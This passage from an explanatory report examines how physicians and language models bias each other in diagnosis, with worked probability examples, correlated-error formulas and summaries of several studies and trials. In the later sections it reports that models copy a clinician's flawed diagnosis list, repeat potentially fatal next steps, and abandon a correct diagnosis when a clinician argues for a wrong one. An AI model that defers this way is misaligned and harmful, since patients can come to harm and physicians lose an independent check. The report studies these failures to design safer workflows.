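The labels affected whom the doctors treated, and therefore what evidence they saw. In the second experiment, doctors gave the drug to an average of 23 or 24 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive and 11 of the 30 others. They would have seen about 16 treated patients recover in the first group and eight in the second. The recovery rates were the same, but a doctor who remembered only the successes would conclude that the labels were right. Doctors who treated more of the patients with low-sensitivity labels also tended to rate the drug as more effective for them, although one may not have caused the other.

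The ratings for patients labelled highly sensitive were nearly the same in both experiments and close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Many doctors may have judged the drug by that percentage without comparing it with recovery among untreated patients. In the first experiment, they left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, so they had little basis for comparison.

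The AI label explains only part of the mistake. Doctors rated the useless drug at 47 even for patients who supposedly had low sensitivity, seemingly because the high natural recovery rate convinced them that it worked. The label added about 20 points for the other group. An earlier version of the experiment, with members of the public, produced the same pattern without attributing the labels to an AI, so the danger may apply to any authoritative label.

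Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the labels could have been sensible at first, since the doctors knew nothing about the disease or how reliable the system was. Real physicians would have a medical history, guidelines and colleagues to consult. But the doctors in these experiments received clearer and faster feedback than most physicians get, and on average they still did not correct the labels. In the first experiment, neither the doctors' attitudes to AI nor their opinion of this system's reliability predicted how much the labels influenced their treatment decisions. Asking physicians how much they trust AI may therefore not identify those who need help.

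### How an expert and a model can confirm each other's mistakes

In Vinas and colleagues' experiments, the labels stayed the same whatever the doctors did. A language model's next answer depends on what the physician writes, so an early mistake can influence both of them in turn. In the invented case, this could happen as follows:

1. The model ranks pneumonia first.
2. The physician starts to think of the patient as having pneumonia, and asks about her cough but not about swelling in her legs.
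3. The D-dimer result arrives, and the physician writes, "My pneumonia patient has a high D-dimer, still happy with the plan?"
4. The model receives its own earlier answer, a question that assumes pneumonia, and no information about the patient's legs. It replies that pneumonia remains the most likely diagnosis and the plan is sound.
5. The physician takes this as confirmation and becomes less likely to order a scan.

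The reply in step 4 looks like a second opinion, but much of it may be an echo of the first. The made-up probabilities from the start of the case show how much this matters. After the high D-dimer result, the chance of pneumonia is 48% and the chance of a clot is 36%. Suppose that a truly independent adviser would say "pneumonia" for 80% of patients who have it and 30% of those who don't. If such an adviser says "pneumonia", its probability rises to:

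(0.48 × 0.8) / (0.48 × 0.8 + 0.52 × 0.3) = 0.71

The chance of a clot falls to (0.36 × 0.3) / 0.54, or 20%. But if the wording of the question and the earlier answer would lead the model to say "pneumonia" whatever the patient had, its reply provides no information, and the chance is still 36%. A physician who mistakes that reply for an independent opinion will believe the chance is 20%, the same as before the D-dimer result.

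The same process can also strengthen a correct diagnosis. If the first answer was right, the physician and the model will agree on it sooner, and the patient may get treatment faster. But the physician's confidence will rise in the same way if the first answer was wrong, so that confidence is a poor guide to whether the diagnosis is correct.

Experiments support several parts of this loop. In the Pakistani trial, wrong advice changed physicians' diagnoses, and in Vinas and colleagues' study, labels changed which patients doctors treated. Zuo and colleagues found that models were less accurate when a simulated patient insisted on a wrong diagnosis, and Kumaran and colleagues found that showing a model its own earlier answer made it more confident in that answer. These results come from different people, models and tasks, so multiplying the effects would not give a reliable estimate of the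 whole loop's effect.

None of these experiments measures the full loop. They do not record how often physicians repeat a model's diagnosis in their next question, or how much weight they give to its agreement. The Madrid copilot comes closest to a setting where the loop could occur with a real language model, because the doctor's questions affected the transcript the copilot used for its next suggestions. But the trial compared only the doctors' final diagnoses, so its results can't show how much of the effect came from that feedback.

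Researchers could test this directly by randomly giving physicians a right or wrong first answer from the model and recording their follow-up questions. They could then put each question to the model in the original conversation and in a fresh context, in both the physician's wording and neutral wording, and measure how each reply changed the physician's decision. This would separate the influence of the model's earlier answer from that of the physician's wording.

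## Getting independent evaluations from a model

Independent re-evaluation means assessing a case again without seeing the first assessment. A physician can get this from a language model by controlling what each session contains. Researchers have directly tested some of the seven steps below, but none of their experiments covers the whole sequence.

### The procedure, applied to the invented patient

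1. Fix the criteria before listing options. The physician writes down how to compare the diagnoses: how well each explains all the findings, how dangerous it would be to miss, and which test could confirm or exclude it.
2. Generate the options in one session. The physician asks for every diagnosis that could explain the findings, including combinations, and then asks what is missing. The model might list pneumonia, heart failure, a clot, and a clot together with pneumonia.
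3. Remove authorship and earlier scores. The physician deletes phrases such as "my pneumonia patient" and "clot risk: low", and doesn't mention which diagnosis the model ranked first. The cough, the temperature, the X-ray, the week in bed and the D-dimer result all stay in.
4. Evaluate each option in a fresh context. Four new sessions each receive the case, the criteria and one diagnosis. In each, the model gives the evidence for and against that diagnosis and suggests the next test.
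5. Vary the order and wording. Four more sessions compare the whole list. Two of them describe the cough and temperature first, and two describe the week in bed first. In each pair, one session lists pneumonia first and the other lists it last. The descriptions are also worded differently, and any probability appears both ways, as in "a 36% chance of a clot and a 64% chance of no clot".
6. Compare the results. The physician looks at what each session recommends doing as well as how it ranks the diagnoses. All four comparisons might put pneumonia first while only three recommend a scan.
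7. Send disagreements to a person. The physician decides about the scan, ideally with a colleague who hasn't seen the model's answers.

The last step is easy for this patient because the guideline calls for a scan after a high D-dimer, regardless of the recommendations from the sessions. The procedure is more useful when no accepted rule determines what to do, such as when a patient hasn't improved after two days of antibiotics.

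The example uses nine sessions. Software could run most of them in parallel, but someone still has to prepare the case and read the results. A physician in a hurry could just delete the earlier diagnosis from the description and ask again in a fresh context, since those two steps have the best experimental support.

### Costs and evidence

| Step | Bias it targets | Main cost | Evidence for the remedy |
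|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the criteria | Picking criteria that suit a favoured option | May omit a criterion that turns out to matter | Inferred from Hwang and colleagues' experiments on emphasis |
| Generate options in one session | An option set that is too narrow | More weak options to assess | Partly direct: Wu and colleagues asked models for complete recommendations |
| Remove authorship and earlier scores | Anchoring and self-attribution bias | Editing time, and loss of earlier findings that were correct | Direct for wrong labels: Kapetanovic and colleagues |
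| Use a fresh context for each option | Self-attribution bias and choice-supportive bias | More sessions, and loss of facts from the conversation | Direct for code (Khullar and colleagues) and factual questions (Kumaran and colleagues) |
| Vary order and wording | Order effects and framing | Several times as many sessions | Direct for probabilities (Zhang and colleagues), otherwise inferred |
| Compare the results | Relying on one chance answer | Reading time | Inferred from differences between repeated runs |
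| Send disagreements to a person | Errors that the sessions don't share | Expert time | Inferred from comparisons of doctors' and models' errors |

The fresh context has strong support in code review, but nobody has measured the same improvement for treatment plans.

Removing earlier conclusions can also remove correct ones. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (2026) describes an experiment on faults in industrial equipment, in which language models could see a specialised diagnostic tool's verdict. When the tool was wrong and the model had been right on its own, models gave the tool's wrong answer 16.4 percentage points more often after seeing the verdict than after simply being asked again (95% interval 9.5 to 22.6). Two of the models accounted for most of this effect. The more common failure, however, was not using the verdict when the tool was right and the model was wrong. Hiding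 the verdict would prevent models from copying the tool's errors, but it would also prevent them from using the tool to correct their own.

Whether to keep a conclusion in the description therefore depends on where it came from. A radiologist's reading of the X-ray should stay because it adds information the model didn't have. Deleting the model's own "probable pneumonia" loses little, since it rests on facts already in the description.

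Medical researchers who use models as judges rarely check for these biases. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) examined 49 studies in which models evaluated medical text. Three tested whether order affected the verdict, two tested whether models favoured their own work, and 36 tested for no bias at all. The review proposes that a judge's scores should vary by less than 5% when the same content appears in a different order. It describes this threshold as a starting point because nobody has validated it on clinical tasks.

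### What a fresh context loses

A conversation can contain facts that the original description did not. Suppose the physician mentioned in the fifth message that the patient is allergic to penicillin, or that her left calf is swollen. A new session that starts from the first message would lack that fact, and its recommendation could be worse or even dangerous. It would also lack the physician's corrections, anything the model looked up and any useful calculations. Losses like these may explain why models wrote worse code after researchers deleted the models' earlier replies.

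Missing facts can also make a reviewer too lenient. A prescription that is right for one patient can harm another who takes different drugs. None of the 49 studies that Li and colleagues reviewed checked whether the judging model had the patient's wider history or used it properly.

One remedy is to keep a list of facts outside the conversation, with the source and time of each, and start each new session with that list instead of the transcript. The physician should write the list from the patient's record or check it against that record. If the model summarises the conversation instead, the summary may bring back the framing that the new session was meant to remove. Adding the list to the old conversation would probably help less, since restating the facts only partly restored accuracy in Laban and colleagues' experiment.

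Some facts also reveal the earlier conclusion. The entry "Antibiotics started at 14:00" shows that somebody suspected an infection, but it has to stay because a reviewer needs to know which drugs the patient is taking and whether they are working. A second assessment of a patient who is already being treated can therefore be only partly independent.

### When earlier answers help

A model's earlier answers can also correct a bias. In *B-score* (ICML 2025), Vo, Taesiri and colleagues asked eight models each of 36 questions 30 times in separate sessions and 30 times in one continuous conversation. The questions included requests for random choices and opinions, as well as easy and hard factual questions. When GPT-4o had to pick a random digit in separate sessions, it chose 7 about 70% of the time. In one conversation, where it could see its earlier picks, it chose each digit about 10% of the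 time.

The B-score of an answer a is the difference between how often the model gives it in the two settings:

B(a) = P(a in separate sessions) − P(a in one conversation)

A high score means the model gives an answer more often in separate sessions than in a conversation that includes its earlier answers. When GPT-4o was asked to choose at random, its most common answer fell from 77% of responses in separate sessions to 29% in a conversation. The fall was smaller for opinions (89% to 68%) and hard factual questions (68% to 39%), and the share barely changed for easy questions.

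These results seem to contradict Kumaran and colleagues' finding that a model becomes more confident in its first answer when it can see that answer, but the tasks differ. Earlier answers are relevant to choosing a random digit, because a good series depends on which digits have already come up, but they have no bearing on a city's latitude. Asking the same question 30 times may also suggest that the user wants a different answer. That could explain why GPT-4o moved away from its usual answer on hard questions. Even when the usual answer is wrong, the new one may be wrong too.

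Seeing its earlier answers should therefore help a model when a good answer depends on them, and do harm when the model treats one of them as evidence. It should help with listing diagnoses, because a model that can see its list can add something different. This is an inference, since Vo and colleagues did not test lists of diagnoses, but it is why we suggest generating the options in one session and evaluating them in others.

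Vo and colleagues also used the B-score to decide which answers to accept. In four models on standard question sets, combining it with a simpler measure, how often the answer appeared across separate sessions, raised the accuracy of these decisions by only 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points. Combining it with the model's stated confidence, which was a poor guide on its own, raised accuracy by 5 to 18 points. A physician who has already repeated a question in several fresh sessions would probably gain little by also repeating it in one conversation.

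### Why a second run is not a second opinion

Starting a new session removes the model's earlier answer from its context, but any bias it learned in training remains. If a model has learned to underestimate the likelihood of blood clots in patients with a fever, it will tend to do so in every session. Nine sessions that agree on pneumonia therefore show that the model is consistent, but the patient may still have a clot.

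The value of a second reviewer depends on how often both reviewers are wrong about the same case. Let p be each reviewer's error rate and r the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the reviewers always fail on the same cases. The probability that both are wrong is:

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

The term p² is the probability for independent reviewers. The other term is the covariance of their errors, which measures the additional overlap. For reviewers who are each wrong 10% of the time, the formula gives these results:

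| Correlation r | Both wrong | Share of one reviewer's errors that the other gets right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 81% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

Two runs of the same model can make highly correlated errors even if their answers sometimes differ. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, is wrong 10% of the time, and gives different answers on two runs in 4% of cases. Exactly one run is wrong in each of those cases, so each run is wrong alone in 2% of cases, and both are wrong in 8%. The correlation between their errors is then (0.08 − 0.01) / 0.09, or about 0.78.

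This also limits what step 7 can achieve, because a person sees only the cases where the reviewers disagree. With a correlation of 0.5, two reviewers of yes-or-no questions disagree on 9% of cases. They agree on the other 91%, and about 6% of those answers are wrong. If the reviewers were independent, only 1.2% of the answers they agreed on would be wrong.

Reviewers may have different error rates, p₁ and p₂. The general formula, which Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use for pairs of models, is:

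p₁p₂ + r × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

Even a weak correlation between clinicians' errors and a model's can greatly increase how often both are wrong. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) gives an invented example of a hospital where clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of cases and a model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.7% of cases. Instead, both are wrong in 1.5%, about twice as many, although the correlation between their errors is only 0.10.

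Using different kinds of reviewers does not guarantee independent errors, because some cases are hard for everyone. Amoei and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment with 27 independently written versions of a program. Across a million tests, the versions failed together much more often than they would have by chance. Similarly, a clot that causes a fever and a shadow on the X-ray could mislead both a physician and a model, even if they reason differently.

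Two reviews are also no longer independent if one reviewer sees the other's answer. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial of doctors working with a model. The model's list included all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered after the clinician, but in only 3% when it answered first.

### How often different models make the same mistakes

A second opinion from a different company's model may be less independent than it seems. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* and found that their mistakes overlap a great deal. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they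 came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

These percentages measure how often wrong answers match, so they can't serve as r in the formula. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured r itself. Nine models from seven families judged how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it follows from it or contradicts it. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that n models are worth:

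n / [1 + (n − 1)r] = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

Adding more models of the same kind could not raise this number above 1/r, about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of that quality would almost never all be wrong together. Some of the answers counted as errors may be defensible, because Kohli deliberately included many sentences that people disagree about.

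Newer models have similar correlations. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found average correlations of 0.46 and 0.38 on two sets of questions for 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Chen also gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, and all 67 failed on 17 of them (5.2%), about 2.5 times the rate that a standard statistical model predicts from the correlations between pairs. A hospital that checks models only in pairs could therefore underestimate how often all the models in a panel will fail together. However, 17 problems is a small sample, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model look wrong.

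Models' errors can overlap more when they estimate probabilities. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, while the correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3. These errors have a size and a direction, so the figure isn't directly comparable with correlations between right and wrong answers. But it suggests that averaging three models' estimates of the chance of a clot might not reduce the error much.

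Choosing models from different families does little to keep them from accepting the same false claims. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models with public weights on true-or-false claims, using simple classifiers to infer from each model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. With one type of classifier, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of models mattered far more than whether they came from the same family.

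The formula helps to explain this. For two reviewers who are each wrong 10% of the time, reducing r from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the chance that both are wrong from 4.2% to 3.3%. Keeping r at 0.36 but reducing each error rate to 7% lowers that chance to 2.8%. A slightly more accurate reviewer can therefore be a better choice than one whose errors are less correlated with the other reviewer's.

### What panels of models are good for

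A panel of models is more likely to produce the right answer than to select it. In the experiment on Colombian law, at least one of 15 models gave the right answer to 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Medical diagnosis shows a similar pattern. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) combined ranked lists of diagnoses from five models on 2,133 written cases. The combined list of five diagnoses included the correct one more often than any single model's list, but its first diagnosis was only about as accurate as the best model's first choice. A physician could therefore ask several models to add to the list of diagnoses in step 2, but should not treat their agreement on pneumonia as separate confirmations.

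Combining models with doctors worked better than combining models alone. When a model's list omitted the correct diagnosis, an individual physician named it in 30% to 38% of cases, depending on the model. Most of the models were more accurate than the average physician, so the physicians helped because they made different mistakes. This is the best evidence for sending disagreements to a person, although Zöller and colleagues combined the diagnoses with a formula and did not ask anyone to settle a disagreement. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are old. Newer models probably miss fewer diagnoses, and doctors may be less able to supply the ones these models still miss.

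Panels of models can also be good at grading. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a panel of models and a second group of human experts both scored diagnoses that expert panels had already scored. The models' scores correlated with the original scores at 0.68, compared with 0.40 for the second group's, although the human comparison used only 30 cases and the models' used 300. Even so, the result suggests that human reviewers are inconsistent too, and that a panel of models can be more reliable than they are even when its errors are correlated.

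### Training against choice-supportive bias

All these measures leave the model itself unchanged. Another approach is to train it to evaluate options fairly even when it can see which one it chose. Some of the researchers who measured choice-supportive bias in hiring decisions tried this in December 2025. Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation*, built their training examples as follows:

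1. A model invents options with neutral names, such as "Car A" and "Car B", and gives each some positive, negative and neutral features. Two other model evaluators check which features are positive, negative or neutral.
2. "Decoupling" examples have the model evaluate the same features twice, once as part of a chosen option and once as part of a rejected one. The features stay the same, so whether an option was chosen is no longer a useful clue to how good it is.
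3. "Contextual" examples have the model choose an option using only the stated facts, and then answer questions about those facts, such as which option a feature belongs to. Some of the features are new, to catch guessing.

The researchers trained four models on 2,000 decoupling examples followed by 500 contextual ones, then repeated their earlier tests. The bias fell by an average of 81.5% in the memory task, where models match features to options, and 94.3% in the evaluation task, where they interpret neutral features. Before training, GPT-4o-mini scored chosen options 4.30 points higher than rejected ones in the evaluation task, on a scale from −5 to 5. After training, the gap was 0.23 points.

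The percentages can make a small change look large. Qwen3-235B's gap was initially only 0.46 points, so reducing it to 0.04 counts as a 91.3% improvement. The training distributed GPT-4o-mini's memory errors more evenly but didn't make them less common. Before training, it correctly matched 66.1% of positive features for chosen options and 34.0% for rejected ones. Afterwards, the figures were 46.6% and 53.4%, so the average stayed at about 50%.

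Both types of example were necessary. Training on decoupling examples alone reduced the bias in the evaluation task by 88.2% but made it worse in the memory task. The researchers also tried four kinds of prompt without training, and the results were inconsistent. Asking for step-by-step reasoning halved GPT-4o-mini's bias in the memory task but made Qwen's, which had been small, about six times as large.

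The tests closely resembled the training examples, with invented options and lists of features, so they don't show that a trained model would revise a diagnosis properly. Zhuang and colleagues checked for side effects with only one other benchmark, on social stereotypes. Scores barely changed, but a hospital can't assume from this that the training leaves a model's medical ability intact.

### Warnings and steering

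A warning in the prompt takes much less work than training, but its effect depends on the bias. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested debiasing instructions on three models. The instructions made the models much less likely to pick whichever option came first, improving a measure of independence from position by about 40 points out of 100. They also raised accuracy on questions about social stereotypes by 5.9 points. But accuracy fell by 4.4 points on judgement tasks, which include anchoring and sunk costs. Anchoring is the closest of these biases to the physician's problem, so telling the model to ignore its earlier diagnosis is no substitute for deleting the diagnosis.

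The researchers also tried steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it writes:

h′ = h − αv

As before, h is the model's list of numbers for a token, and α sets the strength of the change. The direction v is the average difference between the model's activity under prompts that encourage a bias and its activity under prompts that discourage it. This method subtracts a direction linked to a family of biases, whereas Armstrong's method removed a direction linked to the model's earlier answer.

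Steering reduced the share of biased responses by 26% to 32% in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. Llama's average score across 25 tests of other abilities fell by less than one percentage point. Qwen's fell by 19.0 points when the researchers steered it against judgement biases, which would be far too large a drop for a model used in a hospital.

Random directions also reduced the bias, and the directions Huang and colleagues derived did only 1.6% better. Steering may therefore work partly by disturbing the model generally rather than removing a specific bias. Users of commercial models cannot use steering or Armstrong's method, but they can control what goes into each session.

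## Dividing the work between expert and model

The physician also controls when the model answers and whether it sees the physician's own opinion first. In the invented case, the influence started with the model. If the first message had included "I think this is pneumonia", it would have started with the physician instead. The main ways of ordering the work differ in whose judgement they protect:

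| Order of work | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers first | The model's judgement, because the expert has not yet given an opinion | The expert's independence |
| The expert answers first and shows the model the answer | The expert's first judgement | The model's independence, and some time |
| Both answer separately, then someone compares the answers | Both judgements | More time, and often a second expert to settle disagreements |
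| The model comments only when it detects a likely error | The expert's first judgement and attention | Help with errors the model misses, which its silence may make harder to notice |

### A trial of both orders

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested whether doctors do better when the model answers before or after they do. They randomly assigned 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, to one order or the other. Each physician had an hour for up to six written cases based on real patients, and together they completed 254 cases.

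The model was a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a diagnostic collaborator. Physicians in the model-first group pasted in the case at the start and could use the model throughout. Those in the model-second group began with conventional resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, and then pasted in the case along with their answers. The model was supposed to analyse the case independently, list where its analysis and the physician's agreed and disagreed, and criticise both. The physicians then kept or revised their answers.

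Two physicians scored each answer out of 19 without knowing where it came from. They gave marks for the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

| | Average score | Gain over conventional resources, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional resources | 75% | |
| Model second | 82% | 6.8 (4.0 to 9.6) |
| Model first | 85% | 9.9 (4.7 to 15) |

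The 75% comes from the model-second group's own first answers, so that group's gain includes any benefit of looking at the case again. No group took a second look without the model, so that benefit can't be separated from the model's effect.

The model-first group scored 3.0 points higher overall than the other group, a difference that could be due to chance (−1.7 to 7.6). It scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (1.1 to 16). These parts most directly affect a patient, but they carry only 4 of the 19 marks, so this advantage adds less than 2 points to the total. This was one of several secondary comparisons, and the low end of its interval is close to zero, so the result needs repeating.

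Consulting the model second raised physicians' marks for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases but lowered them in 12.

The preprint reports the model's score without a physician as 90% in the abstract, 87% in the results and a median of 89.5% in the discussion. The 90% is probably the rounded median, so 87% is the figure to compare with the other averages. On any of these figures, physicians with the model did not outperform the model alone. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of models' second opinions, draws the same conclusion from the version of the trial published in 2026. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled many studies and also found no consistent advantage for collaboration over the model alone.

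### When the model copies the expert

While reading the transcripts, Everett and colleagues noticed that the model's supposedly independent analysis resembled what the physician had pasted in. The model was instructed to finish its own analysis "BEFORE making any consideration" of the physician's input. To check whether it followed this instruction, they drew a random sample of 58 cases, 29 from each group and matched by patient, and compared the model's answers with the first answers of physicians in the model-second group.

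In the analysis that Amoei and colleagues cite, the model listed all of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had seen them and 3% when it hadn't. For the next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and the sample is small, but the difference for diagnoses is about 14 cases compared with one.

Some of the agreement may have been sensible, because a physician's opinion is evidence. But the physician would read the model's list as a second opinion, and in about half of the cases it included every diagnosis the physician had thought of. The model could list only five diagnoses, so each one it copied left less room for new ones.

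Several of the same researchers then ran a much larger test without live physicians. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) used 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 21 configurations of eight models. Each configuration analysed each case 20 times under three conditions: alone, with an expert's list of diagnoses and next steps, and with a flawed list. The flawed list left out the correct diagnosis and replaced the next steps with poor ones that an inexperienced doctor might suggest. As before, the researchers instructed the models not to mimic the clinician.

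With the expert's list, the models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average. With the flawed list, they included it 5.4 points less often. The expert's list already contained the correct diagnosis, so a model could achieve the gain by copying it. A model that suggests a clot adds little if the physician has already thought of one. Physicians need the suggestion when they have missed the diagnosis, but in that situation showing the model their list made it less likely to suggest the correct one.

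Seeing the expert's list may also have helped the models rank the diagnoses, since all 21 configurations put the correct one first more often afterwards. *Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions*, a trade report on a 2025 study by Lam and colleagues, also reports that models ranked diagnoses better after receiving pooled input from several clinicians. A hospital could get this benefit by asking the model for its own list first and then giving it the clinicians' opinions.

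The loss varied greatly between models. GPT-4o included the correct diagnosis 29.8 percentage points less often after seeing the flawed list, while Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points without reasoning, but only 1.7 to 4.4 points when it did more than minimal reasoning before answering. Reasoning made no consistent difference to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The models also repeated dangerous advice. Clinicians had rated how much harm each poor next step could do. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the potentially fatal steps at least once across its 20 runs, while Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting repeated 11.1%. Keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of a model's runs cut the average share of potentially fatal steps repeated from 32.1% to 5.3%, but it also removed about a fifth of the expert's helpful steps.

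Lopez and colleagues added a statement of doubt, beginning "I am not confident in my reasoning", to the prompt before the clinician's list. This recovered most of the lost diagnoses in the three models they tried it on, and a good list still helped. However, none of the prompts reliably stopped GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous steps. A physician who is wrong may also feel sure, and would then have no reason to add the statement.

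Withholding the expert's answer until the model has given its own is safer than telling the model to ignore it, because the model may still copy an answer it can see. For example, a physician can record "probable pneumonia" in the notes, give the model only the findings, and compare the two opinions afterwards.

The comparison can introduce the same problem. If the physician tells the model "I disagree, I think it's a clot", its next reply is no longer independent. Lopez and colleagues measured this by having a simulated clinician argue for a diagnosis after the model had chosen one:

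| Model | Switched from a wrong diagnosis to the clinician's right one | Switched from the right diagnosis to the clinician's plausible wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |

When GPT-4o switches to a clinician's answer, the switch is almost worthless as evidence that the clinician is right, because the model would have switched either way. GPT-5 with reasoning was about four times as likely to switch when the clinician was right, so its switching is better evidence. But it also rejected about three-quarters of good corrections. Lopez and colleagues recommend that clinicians ask for a model's opinion before giving their own if the model tends to conform. If it rarely switches, they recommend treating its answer as a separate second opinion and not trying to change it.

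### How much an expert's title counts

Who an opinion is attributed to can also change a model's answer. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave four models yes-or-no questions on reading comprehension, multi-step reasoning and moral judgement. Before the model answered, the prompt stated that a group of friends, experts or other language models had all given the same answer. The researchers invented these groups and made their answer correct about half the time.

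When a group of nine was wrong about a reading question, the models gave the same wrong answer 36.5% of the time if the group consisted of experts and 16.0% if it consisted of other language models. For moral questions, the figures were 63.9% and 38.7%. Groups of friends had about as much influence as groups of language models. With no group, the models answered 10% to 12% of the reading questions wrongly, so the other models added only a few percentage points and the experts added about 25.

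In another experiment, one person and one language model gave opposite answers. The models being tested usually kept their original answer. When they changed it on a reading question, they switched to the person's answer 91% of the time if the person was an expert, but 40% if the person was a friend.

Paying more attention to experts is reasonable, and the models could not have known that these experts were fictitious. The experiment therefore shows how much an expert label affects the models' answers, but not that models give real experts too much weight. The models could reply only "yes" or "no", and might weigh the opinion more carefully if they could explain their answer. Still, "the consultant thinks it's pneumonia" could bias a model more than "someone suggested pneumonia", so a physician who wants an independent assessment should leave out both the opinion and the job title.

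### Separate answers and a tiebreaker

If the expert and the model answer separately, someone has to decide what to do when they disagree. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied a procedure they call the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI system each answer without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands; otherwise, a second person, who also works without AI advice, decides between them.

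The researchers tested this procedure on existing data rather than live, using ten datasets with more than 41,000 yes-or-no decisions on questions such as whether a skin lesion was cancerous or a video was fake. They combined the answers of people who had worked without AI to calculate how accurate the tree would have been, then compared that with the accuracy of people who had received the AI's advice. The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points on average (3.73 to 5.27).

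Using a tiebreaker worked better than letting people revise their own answers because people were reluctant to change their minds. When the AI disagreed with someone and was right, the person switched to its answer only 34% of the time. A tiebreaker with no earlier answer to defend sided with the AI in 71% of such cases.

Across all cases in which the AI was wrong, the tree was about 12 points less accurate than people with advice. People who had received advice kept their own correct answer in 80% of disagreements, while the tiebreaker rejected the AI's wrong answer in only 47%. The tree was still more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time.

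The tree also requires a second expert whenever the first one and the AI disagree, which happened in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the data. Part of its advantage may come from that extra person. An emergency physician working alone at night may not have a second expert to consult. If the first physician and the model both miss the clot, their answer stands without further review.

### Why the best order depends on accuracy

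Berger and colleagues also derived formulas for the accuracy of both methods. Let e be the expert's accuracy and m the model's. Let h be the share of correct opposing advice that the expert accepts, and f the share of wrong opposing advice that the expert accepts. If the errors are independent and the tiebreaker is as accurate as the first expert, then:

accuracy with advice = em + e(1 − m)(1 − f) + (1 − e)mh

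accuracy with a tiebreaker = em + e(1 − m)e + (1 − e)me

In both formulas, the first term covers cases where the expert and the model are both right. The second covers cases where only the expert is right, and the third covers cases where only the model is. The next table applies the formulas to made-up accuracies. The "cautious" expert accepts advice at the average rates in Berger and colleagues' data, with h at 34% and f at 20%. The "deferential" expert accepts 90% of correct opposing advice and 80% of wrong opposing advice.

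| Expert alone | Model alone | Cautious expert with advice | Deferential expert with advice | Tiebreaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90% | 77.8% | 88.7% | 86.8% |
| 80% | 80% | 82.2% | 81.6% | 89.6% |
| 90% | 70% | 87.0% | 74.7% | 93.6% |

The deferential expert can barely tell good advice from bad. Deferring still raises their accuracy from 70% to 88.7% when the model is much better, but lowers it from 90% to 74.7% when the model is much worse. The tiebreaker is the best option in the other two rows, but real errors overlap, so the formula overstates the tiebreaker's accuracy.

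When the model answers first, it has more influence over the expert, which probably increases both h and f. This should improve decisions on average if the model is more accurate than the expert, and worsen them if it is less accurate. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the model alone scored 87% and physicians with conventional resources scored 75%, so almost anything that moved physicians towards the model's answers would have raised their scores. The trial's results for model-first work may not apply to specialists who know more than the model about a rare disease.

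The expert can also be more accurate on some cases and the model on others. A model may be better than the physician at listing causes of breathlessness but have no information about how ill the patient looks. Amoei and colleagues recommend measuring clinicians' and models' errors on the same cases, because errors that share a label such as "anchoring" may not occur on the same patients. If nobody has made that comparison, having the expert and the model answer separately is a sensible choice for serious decisions, since nobody has to know in advance whose judgement is better.

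### A model that sometimes stays silent

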